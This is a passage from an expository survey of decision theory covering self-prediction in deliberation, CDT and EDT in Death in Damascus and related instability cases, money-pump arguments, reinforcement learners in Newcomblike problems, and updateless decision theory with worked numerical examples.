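Levi also thinks that an agent can predict her later choices, and he denies that choosing a complete plan in advance is equivalent to choosing each step when it comes. In the card game, Alice would like to choose a policy of hiding a Low card before she draws. On Levi's view, unless she can bind herself, she can only predict at that point whether she will hide it.

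Now suppose the woman has joined anyway and is at home one evening, deciding whether to go to the gym. Her record suggests that she will stay home. Joyce would allow her to be confident that she will go, as long as this confidence is part of deciding to go and she regards the decision as sufficient to make her go. Whether she can regard it as sufficient depends on why she stayed home before. If she never decided to go, her record only shows what she used to decide. If she often decided to go but stayed home anyway, her record is evidence that her decisions don't reliably lead to action, and Joyce's condition isn't met.

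*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds no good argument for banning self-predictions from deliberation completely. But it holds that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person still apply to some extent to people who fall short of them. If so, the woman's probable failure doesn't cancel her reasons to go.

It is less clear whether self-fulfilling beliefs explain the freedom Joyce describes. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but someone with evidence about how the coin will land should still use that evidence before the toss. Similarly, the woman's belief that she will go may be justified once she has it, but this doesn't show that she could ignore her record beforehand. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that accounts like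 Velleman's and Joyce's also give people this freedom over beliefs they form in response to evidence, and that these accounts rely on a flawed notion of justification.

### Deciding and predicting as different kinds of knowledge

According to another explanation, from Liu and Price, the agent can set its record aside because its own view of its act differs in kind from an observer's. They draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it is raining, she normally considers the weather, not her own mind. Philosophers call this feature of first-person thought transparency. Similarly, she normally answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do, while an observer has to answer it from evidence about her.

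In an example from Liu and Price, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. She means the second question as a request for a prediction, but while the guest is making up his mind, he can only hear it as a repeat of the first. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a similar contrast. A decision gives someone a view of their own future based on their reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. A volunteer whose thoughts scientists control through a brain chip can predict a lunchtime walk without having decided on it, if they know the scientists plan to send them on one.

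Liu and Price grant that the guest's phone could estimate from past orders how likely he is to have toast. They think it is a question about words whether the guest and phone together count as an agent with an act credence. In their view, much of the dispute between Joyce and Levi is also about words. Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't, but neither thinks that being likely to do something is a reason to do it.

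Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, presents the thesis as the view that deliberating agents can't rationally take into account evidence about what they are likely to do. This version avoids the problem of vanishing credences, because the diner can keep his credence without using it. But it still seems too strong for prediction problems, where an agent's likely act is also evidence about the state of the world.

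### What EDT and CDT need

EDT's conditional credences are normally defined by dividing by the credence in the act, so the strong thesis would leave EDT's values undefined. Spohn himself suggested avoiding this by letting an agent have conditional credences without act credences. As Liu and Price note, Frank Ramsey observed in 1929 that someone can have a degree of belief in p given q without having a definite degree of belief in q. An agent could then be 99% confident that the million is there given that it one-boxes, while having no credence about whether it will one-box. EDT's values for the two acts would be the same as before.

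This works only if the agent's other credences don't determine its credence about its own act. Suppose it also thinks that 99% of the people whom the predictor expected to one-box do so, and that 1% of the rest do. Let b be its credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Then b = 0.01 + 0.98q and q = 0.01 + 0.98b, and the only solution is b = q = 0.5. So the agent's other credences give it an act credence, as Rabinowicz shows for the general case.

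Levi takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of the choice given the prediction. To derive the probability of the prediction given the choice, the agent needs a credence in the prediction, which commits it to a credence about its own choice. He concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. But the difficulty doesn't arise if the agent knows only that the predictor correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, because these figures are already conditional on the act.

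CDT is harder to reconcile with the strong thesis because it uses unconditional credences about the states. When the states are correlated with the acts, those credences imply credences about the acts, so if the thesis is true, the agent can't have credences about the states either. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because CDT favours two-boxing whatever the agent's credences about the states.

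In other problems it does matter. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses a case devised by Andy Egan. A man is deciding whether to shoot a king whose death would make things better. Killing the king is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes their hands tremble, so they miss. The man's credence that he has the lesion is 0.75 given that he shoots and 0.125 given that he doesn't.

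Under EDT, shooting is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5, so EDT recommends against it whether or not he has an act credence. For CDT, let q be his act credence for shooting. His credence in the lesion is then 0.125 + 0.625q, so shooting is worth 7.5 − 12.5q. CDT favours shooting at q = 0.28, where it is worth 4, but not at q = 0.8, where it is worth −2.5. If he can't have an act credence, he can say only that the value lies between −5 and 7.5, and CDT gives him no recommendation. If he can have one, noticing that CDT favours shooting may make him more confident that he will shoot, and once q rises above 0.6, CDT no longer favours it.

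## Revising a choice in light of what one seems about to do

In the shooting case, CDT favours shooting only while the man's credence that he will shoot is below 0.6. In some problems, every act looks worse the more confident the agent is of doing it. The best-known example comes from a 1978 paper on CDT by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book names a city, and the man will die if and only if he is in that city tomorrow. The entry is weeks old and is based on a highly reliable prediction of where he will be.

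Suppose the prediction is certain to be right, survival is worth 100, and going to Aleppo costs 10. Let p be the man's act credence for staying in Damascus, assuming he can have one. Since he trusts the prediction completely, p is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. The CDT values are then:

- Staying in Damascus: 100(1 − p)
- Going to Aleppo: 100p − 10

If he leans towards Aleppo, with p at 0.2, staying is worth 80 and going is worth 10. If he leans towards Damascus, with p at 0.9, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 80. Either way, leaning towards one city gives him a reason to choose the other.

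EDT avoids this problem. Given that he stays, he dies without paying for the journey (value 0), and given that he goes, he dies after paying for it (value −10). EDT therefore recommends staying, as does FDT.

Richard Jeffrey suggested that agents should choose only ratifiable acts, those that CDT still favours once the agent supposes it has settled on them. He used this idea to defend EDT in Newcomb's problem, where only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. If the man supposes he has settled on Damascus, he is certain Death will be there, so staying is worth 0 and going to Aleppo is worth 90. If he supposes he has settled on Aleppo, he is certain Death will be there, so going is worth −10 and staying in Damascus is worth 100.

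Harper later suggested that the man toss a coin. If travel is free and no one can predict the toss, a fair coin gives him an even chance of survival, and tossing it is ratifiable. But Armendt warns in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) against solving a problem by adding options to it. The story could also rule out the coin, for example by having Death notice the toss and hunt the man down wherever he went.

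### How deliberation settles

Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, described earlier for EDT in Newcomb's problem, also works with CDT. Each time the man calculates the expected utilities of his acts, he becomes somewhat more confident that he will choose the act with the higher one. Because his act is evidence about what is in Death's book, he also adjusts his credence about where Death will be, and then calculates again.

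Suppose he shifts p by 0.002 for each unit of difference between the two acts, and starts at p = 0.2.

| Round | p | Value of staying | Value of going | Shift in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80 | 10 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 66 | 24 | +0.084 |
| 3 | 0.424 | 57.6 | 32.4 | +0.050 |
| 4 | 0.474 | 52.6 | 37.4 | +0.030 |

The shifts get smaller as the values of the two acts converge, and p approaches 0.55. At that point both acts are worth 45, so the man has no reason to lean further toward either.

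Whether he reaches the resting point depends on how strongly he reacts. If he shifted p by 0.01 per unit, p would jump from 0.2 to 0.9 and back forever. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always reaches the resting point in this problem, while adjustment in separate steps may need to become more cautious over time to reach it.

Philosophers disagree about what the resting point means for the man's choice. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) holds that an ideally rational person is always at such a point, and that the step-by-step story only helps to show that one exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one if there are finitely many acts and states and the rule for adjusting credences is continuous. If there are several, Arntzenius says the person should be at the one with the highest expected utility. On this view, making a "mixed decision" just means ending deliberation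 with certain act credences, here 0.55 for Damascus and 0.45 for Aleppo. The theory therefore evaluates the man's credences rather than his acts, which Arntzenius admits is odd.

James Joyce argues that an agent should use all the freely available relevant information before choosing. In an unstable problem, each round of deliberation provides more of this information until the agent reaches the resting point. The acts are then tied, and the agent may pick either.

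Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. CDT recommends whatever is best by the agent's credences at the time, so if the man has to choose when p is 0.34, he should stay in Damascus. Deliberation takes time, and stopping early can be rational. Someone who can see that deliberation will end in a tie may as well pick immediately.

The man will still have reason to regret his choice once he has made it. Joyce and Armendt accept this, while Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act and thinks that being at the resting point avoids it. At that point CDT values both acts at 45, even though a perfect prediction means that he will die in whichever city he picks. An onlooker who shared his credences about which act he will choose would expect a payoff of 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × (−10) = −4.5.

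### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's best-known objection to CDT uses the same kind of instability. In Arntzenius's numerical version, Johnny can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 given that he presses and 0 given that he doesn't.

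According to CDT, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so Johnny should press. But if he becomes certain that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and pressing is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. Egan objects that it is irrational to choose an act that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

According to the deliberational reply, Johnny shouldn't go straight from the first calculation to a decision, because pressing looks worse as he becomes more confident that he will press. The acts are tied when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 (about 0.09), which corresponds to a credence of 10/99 (about 0.10) that he will press. (Arntzenius's paper has slightly different figures, at which the acts aren't quite tied.) Schwarz therefore denies that, under CDT, Johnny should decide to press. Johnny should instead become undecided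 about pressing and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Armendt adds that Egan takes advice that was right for the agent's initial credences and applies it after they have changed.

Arif Ahmed treats this reply as an alternative to CDT and argues that it is untenable. The reply also leaves open what Johnny should do, since at the resting point CDT allows him either to press or not to press, whereas Egan judged pressing irrational. Armendt suspects that this intuition comes from stopping deliberation after one step. If Johnny were instead sure that he wouldn't press, he would be sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing would look worth 10. This may explain the intuition, but someone who knew only that nine out of ten people who press the button die would also advise Johnny not to press it.

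Ahmed (2010), himself a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against the theory. Arntzenius sees a difference, because a two-boxer who has decided still prefers two boxes, while Johnny would regret either decision as soon as he made it.

### Taking money from CDT agents

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a CDT agent chooses to lose money although it could walk away. A seller offers the agent two boxes for $1 each, and it may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction has a 0.75 chance of being right.

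Whichever box the buyer takes, it has a 0.25 chance of containing $3. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents, so EDT recommends buying neither.

Under CDT, the buyer evaluates each box using his credence that it is full, without taking his own choice as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take the first box and the second box, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would take neither. The first box is full with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. Because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them must therefore be 0.5 or more, and buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box. Once the buyer has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents.

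Further deliberation doesn't help him. Leaning towards one box makes the other look better, but when he is evenly divided between them, each still looks worth at least 50 cents more than its price. No option is ratifiable. If he were sure he would buy neither, he would think both boxes were probably full and want to buy one.

In a second version, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday, he treats this future purchase like any other event he can predict, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. This is a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss.

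Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* derives a guaranteed loss in Death in Damascus itself. Suppose travel is free, so a CDT agent is evenly divided between the cities and, while choosing, gives itself a 50% chance of survival. Together with its choice of city, it can make a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. It calculates an expected gain of 0.5 and accepts. Once it has acted, but before it observes anything else, it infers from its own act that Death is in the same city. A bookmaker now offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if the agent survives. The agent expects to die, so it accepts this too. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so the agent loses 0.5 whether or not it survives.

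The agent can foresee all this, but it will get the second offer whether or not it makes the first bet, so the first bet still looks worth 0.5 when it chooses. Demski concluded that an agent's causal expectations should match its conditional ones for every act it has some chance of taking. He conceded that the loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely.

A commenter objected that in other problems the bets might change which act is best, and so change what the act is evidence of. Demski proposed making the bets tiny, down to around a millionth of a unit, so they wouldn't affect the choice. He later replaced the post with a revised argument. Another commenter suggested that a CDT agent might escape by never finishing its deliberation, since it could reconsider whenever it found itself about to act.

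### Causalist replies

One defence of CDT is that a seller couldn't predict a CDT buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if the buyer is sure to take a box, the seller would be right half the time by guessing and needs to do only slightly better. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in each box she fills. The buyer still thinks that at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, while the seller expects to give away only about 95 cents per sale. Many people are more predictable than that. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

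A buyer with an unpredictable coin could choose a box at random and make money on average. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin above taking the better-looking box, so it doesn't require the toss. The seller could also watch for a coin and empty the boxes if she saw one. The buyer would then lose money by tossing it, so he would go back to choosing a box himself.

Defenders of CDT might also say that the buyer's plans on Monday and Tuesday needn't agree. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but would take both boxes afterwards. Defenders can justify this change because the agent can no longer influence what the predictor puts in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction by Monday. The only difference is that the buyer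 predicts the choice on Monday and makes it on Tuesday.

*Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, by Solomon, responds to a similar case, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has arranged the money so that whichever box the agent takes will probably be empty. Taking the envelope seems sensible, but CDT recommends a box, because at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. Solomon treats the preference for the envelope as ordinary risk aversion, which causalists can either build into their theory or explain away as they do in other cases.

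A risk-averse buyer might also turn down the $1 boxes, since an evenly divided buyer seems to face a roughly even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. But a more accurate seller can afford larger prizes. If she were right 99% of the time, she could put $90 in each box and still profit on average, and few people would be cautious enough to refuse an apparently even chance of winning $89 or losing $1.

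Some causalists reply that EDT loses money too. In an example from Arntzenius, Mary has to bet on each of a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she hears that she will lose, EDT favours the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. If she hears that she will win, EDT still favours the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. She always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a CDT agent always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

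Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes another case, involving a series of choices, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Weatherson thinks such comparisons don't show much, because almost any two theories will each do better than the other in some cases. That is a good answer to the argument that one-boxers end up richer, but it is less effective against Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose buyer could have declined to buy. Mary, in contrast, has to place a bet, though if she could decline, she would do so whenever the predictor announced a loss.

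One can also modify CDT. A buyer who follows the policy that CDT would have chosen on Monday won't pay to cancel the offer, but this makes no difference in the first version, where there is only one choice. Another approach gives the buyer a set of probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second probably is. He judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, and so buys neither box. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer say this approach is worth considering, and conclude that their case is a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT.

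### What a learning agent can settle on

Ratifiability also matters for agents that learn from experience without following an explicit decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The programs are "value-based", meaning they keep an estimate of how much reward each act brings and increasingly favour the acts with the highest estimates. A program's policy can be random, giving each act a probability, and the rewards can depend on these probabilities as well as on the act itself.

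Their main theorem assumes that the agent's probability of choosing an act with a nearly maximal estimated value approaches 1. It also assumes that if the agent's policy settles down, its estimates approach the true values of the acts under that policy. Common learning methods meet the second condition if the agent keeps trying every act, its learning rates are suitable, and rewards vary continuously with the policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the agent settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it chooses with positive probability is a best act given that policy. If some other act were better, its estimated value would eventually be higher, and the agent would move away from the policy.

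In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box contains 5, and the closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. But under any fixed policy, two-boxing brings 5 more than one-boxing, so the only policy the agent can settle on is always two-boxing. The agent compares acts while holding its policy fixed, much as CDT holds the prediction fixed.

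In one version of Death in Damascus, travel is free and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy because the agent then survives half the time. But a learning agent may never settle on it. An epsilon-greedy learner, which chooses the act with the highest estimate except in occasional random trials, never divides its choices evenly, so its policy can't converge here. A softmax learner gives acts with higher estimates a higher probability and strengthens this preference over time. In simulations of a version with unequal rewards, softmax learners reliably found the ratifiable policy if the preference strengthened slowly enough.

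Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and other outcomes depend continuously on the policy. But they constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax learners almost surely never converge, because even a learner close to the only ratifiable policy tends to move away from it.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning the values of acts. It implements an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans using the lowest expected reward across a set of hypotheses, much like the buyer who judges each option by its worst distribution.

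## What updateless decision theory tells an agent to do

The learning agents that settled on two-boxing compared acts while holding their own policy fixed. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent also considers how the world would differ if it were disposed to choose differently, and it weighs the results by the credences it had before it observed anything. Wei Dai published the first version, now called UDT1, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in 2009, and a corrected version, now called UDT1.1, in 2010.

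### Dai's rule

Dai asks the reader to imagine being S, the program that must return an output Y for an input X in the general problem described earlier. X encodes all the program's memories and everything it senses. The program can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z. Any program that calls S on X would receive Y and run differently from then on. A program would also run differently if it contained a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, so preferences about the world become preferences about how that program runs.

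Since the agent may not know which program describes its universe, it has a list of programs that it cares about. An execution history is a complete record of one run of a program. Let E be a combination of histories, one for each program on the list, and let U(E) be its utility. For each output Y, let P_Y(E) be the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of

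Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all the combinations E. If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, it can give every program a fixed weight and add up the weighted utilities. These weights act as its prior credences. The input tells the agent which output it is choosing, but never changes the weights.

Dai left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, and where the probabilities P_Y come from. What S returns on X is a mathematical fact, so the agent needs some way to reason about outputs that S doesn't actually return. Dai assigned this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" subroutine. The examples below take its results as given.

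### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. (A commenter noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported an earlier version, by someone named Korff, in 2007.)

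Dai wrote the problem as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped. The agent starts with a balance of 100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, a predictor works out what S would return on "heads", and the program adds 10,000 if the answer is "give $100". Both sides have a weight of one half, and utility equals the final balance. If the predictor is always right, the results are:

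| Output of S on "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Prior expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A UDT agent therefore pays, though philosophers dispute whether it ought to. An agent that has updated on heads looks only at the heads column, where refusing leaves it with 100 and paying leaves it with nothing. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing, because once the coin has landed heads, the act neither influences the prize nor provides evidence about it.

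The predictor doesn't have to be very good for paying to be the better choice. If it is right with probability a whatever S returns, paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000a, so paying is better whenever a is above 0.505.

Demski and Garrabrant consider their card game an equivalent problem. If Alice's policy is to hide Low cards, she loses 25 cents when the card is Low and saves 75 cents when it is High.

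The recommendation depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent's prior credence is p that it will meet No-mega and 1 − p that it will play Omega's game. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average in Omega's game and nothing from No-mega, while refusing gains $10,000 from No-mega and nothing from Omega. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent uses the same threshold after Omega has appeared, because it still weights the outcomes by its prior credences. Another commenter found this odd and asked why anyone would use their old credences instead of their current ones.

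### Parfit's hitchhiker and a blackmail case

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert without money. The driver is good at reading people and will take the hitchhiker to town only if he expects them to pay him there. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the blogger AlephNeil assigns a utility of 10 to reaching town and 0 to staying in the desert, and subtracts 1 for paying.

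Once in town, the hitchhiker gets 10 for keeping their money or 9 for paying the driver. An agent that updates on having arrived keeps the money. If the driver can foresee this, he leaves the agent in the desert, and it gets 0. A UDT agent considers what would happen if it returned "pay" on the input "in town". The driver would then expect payment and give it a lift, so paying is worth 9 and refusing is worth 0. If the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, paying is worth 8.91 and refusing is worth 0.1.

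If an agent would refuse to pay the driver on receiving the input "in town", it will probably be left in the desert for that reason and never receive that input. The hitchhiker who pays is visibly better off than the people still in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent that pays is $100 poorer, and its compensation lies in a branch that didn't happen. This difference may be why many people find it easier to accept paying the driver.

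UDT can also recommend refusing to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy artificial agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The researcher would lose the same amount as the agent, and so releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. UDT recommends refusing, because a policy of refusing prevents the attack.

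Refusing can still be expensive in a particular case. Suppose the researcher misjudges 5% of agents. A policy of paying then costs 0.95 × $100 million = $95 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.05 × $150 million = $7.5 million. But an agent that refuses and is misjudged loses $150 million to the virus, when paying would have cost it only $100 million.

### Why updateless agents usually behave like Bayesians

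These cases might suggest that a UDT agent can't learn from experience. In most situations, however, it acts exactly as if it had updated. Let Cr(X) be its prior credence that it will receive input X. The prior expected utility of returning Y on X has two parts:

Cr(X) × (expected utility of Y, given X) + Cr(not X) × (expected utility, given that X doesn't occur)

If the output for X makes no difference in the branches where X doesn't occur, the second part is the same for every Y. The difference in prior expected utility between any two outputs is then Cr(X) times the difference in posterior expected utility. Since Cr(X) is positive and the same for every pair, prior and posterior expected utility rank the outputs the same way.

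Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance of dark clouds tomorrow and a 0.7 chance of rain if there are. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1. After seeing the clouds, the agent values taking the umbrella at −1 and leaving it at −7, a difference of 6. Before seeing them, it values the plan "take it if there are clouds" above "leave it if there are clouds" by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Both calculations favor taking the umbrella, because what the agent does if there are clouds doesn't affect its utility if there are none. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice on heads does affect the outcome on tails, where its balance is 10,100 if it would pay on heads and 100 if it wouldn't.

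Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, it gives S the colours drawn so far, and S reports a probability p that the next ball is red. S scores log₂(p) if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white. S tries to maximise its average score over all possible orders of the balls.

There are 3,628,800 orders, and half of them, 1,814,400, begin with a red ball. Only in these does the program call S with the history "red", so the answer to that input affects no other score. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these orders and white in 1,008,000. The average score for this prediction is therefore

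4/9 × log₂(p) + 5/9 × log₂(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 4/9. Answering 4/9 scores about −0.991 on average, compared with −1 for answering one half. A Bayesian who saw a red ball would also give 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. S gets there without setting the weight of any order to zero and rescaling the rest. It can simply leave out the orders that its answer doesn't affect.

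According to AlephNeil, ordinary updating can go wrong in two situations. The agent may be forgetful and receive the same input several times without knowing it. Or the world may contain "telepathic robots", which react to the agent's strategy for an input whether or not the agent has carried it out. Omega and Parfit's driver are both telepathic robots in this sense.

AlephNeil argues that the gene in the smoking lesion differs from Omega, although both are correlated with the agent's act. Omega responds to what the agent's program, S, would return, but a lesion could be correlated with S's output only by having interfered with S's code. UDT chooses the output as if nothing had interfered with the code, so it ignores the correlation and recommends smoking. One commenter thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer seemed like cheating. The objection has some force, because the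 answer depends on how one decides which correlations belong in the mathematical intuition.

### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai had been thinking about copies for years before proposing UDT. In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) admits to an earlier mistake in reasoning about copies of one person. Dai should have used game theory, because the copies are several decision makers whose choices interact, even if they have the same preferences. UDT1 had a similar difficulty.

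Suppose Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. The solution looks trivial because the copies can use their numbers to choose differently. For example, copy 1 could choose A and copy 2 could choose B.

UDT1 has trouble finding this solution because it considers only the output for the input it has received. The copy that receives 1 has to work out what returning A would imply about S's output on 2. If the outputs always match, according to the mathematical intuition, both options are worth nothing. If they always differ, both options are worth $10 to each copy, so the agent may break the tie by choosing A. The other copy runs the same code and reaches the same tie, so it also chooses A, and both get nothing.

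A suitable mathematical intuition would avoid this. It could lead copy 1 to conclude that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 to conclude that copy 1 will choose A. UDT1 would then give the right outputs, but only because someone had built the solution into the intuition beforehand.

UDT1 can also get stuck on an inferior solution. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. A predictor works out what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent's mathematical intuition treats the two choices as independent and gives a 0.9 chance that the other one is $10, then choosing $10 has an expected value of $9 and choosing $20 has an expected value of $2. The agent therefore takes $10 whichever way the coin lands, when it could have had $20.

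UDT1.1 solves both problems by scoring complete policies before using the input, the procedure outlined earlier. McAllister states the two rules side by side. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability of the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. In UDT1.1, it is a function M(f, E), where f is a mapping from every possible input to an output. The agent computes

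Value of f = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every f and applies the best one to X. For the numbered copies, there are four mappings:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best. But this time the copies break the tie before either has used its number, so the same code picks the same mapping in both. If that is the mapping in the second row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

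A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already suggested a similar procedure, in which S imagines its creator filling in a giant lookup table with the best output for every input, then returns the entry for X. With 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are already 1,048,576 tables to compare. Demski and Garrabrant add that this way of choosing makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation the agent might face. In a standard Bayesian model it can, because the prior already includes all of them.

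The correction also relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Two agents with different programs might break the tie differently and both choose A. UDT1.1 by itself gives no general method for coordinating such agents.

### Choosing a policy and ignoring an observation

UDT1.1 differs from EDT and CDT by choosing a policy instead of a single output and by not updating on its input. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows that these are separate changes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box upon seeing it full.

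Suppose the agent sees the million, updates on what it sees, and then chooses a policy. Given that the box is full, the policy "take one box if it is full" gets $1,000,000 and the policy "take both if it is full" gets $1,001,000. The agent takes both, as it would if it compared acts. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, conclude that an agent has to both choose a policy and do so without updating if it is to act as it would have committed itself to act. They prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" for this reason.

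With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that take both boxes find the second one empty in 99% of cases and average $11,000. An agent that judges the policies by its prior takes only the second box when that box is full. It can still take the $1,000 when the second box is empty, so it averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Everitt and colleagues provide a formal example of a theory that evaluates policies while still updating. They study agents that alternate between acting and observing, and extend EDT to this setting in two ways. In sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT), the agent predicts its next observation from its history so far and its next act. In sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT), it also treats the rest of its policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Both theories condition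 on everything the agent has already seen. They fit alongside the others as follows:

| | Evaluates one output or act at a time | Evaluates policies |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on what it has observed | EDT, CDT, SAEDT | SPEDT |
| Uses its prior credences | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |

To see how SPEDT differs from UDT1.1, suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the closed box before choosing. Both kinds of sequential EDT agent would take both boxes after looking, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Suppose also that the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent's initial credence that the closed box contains the million is one half. For a SAEDT agent, looking is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. For a SPEDT agent, looking is worth only $11,000, because it already counts its future two-boxing as evidence that the box is empty. Both agents prefer to take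 one box without looking, which is worth $990,000.

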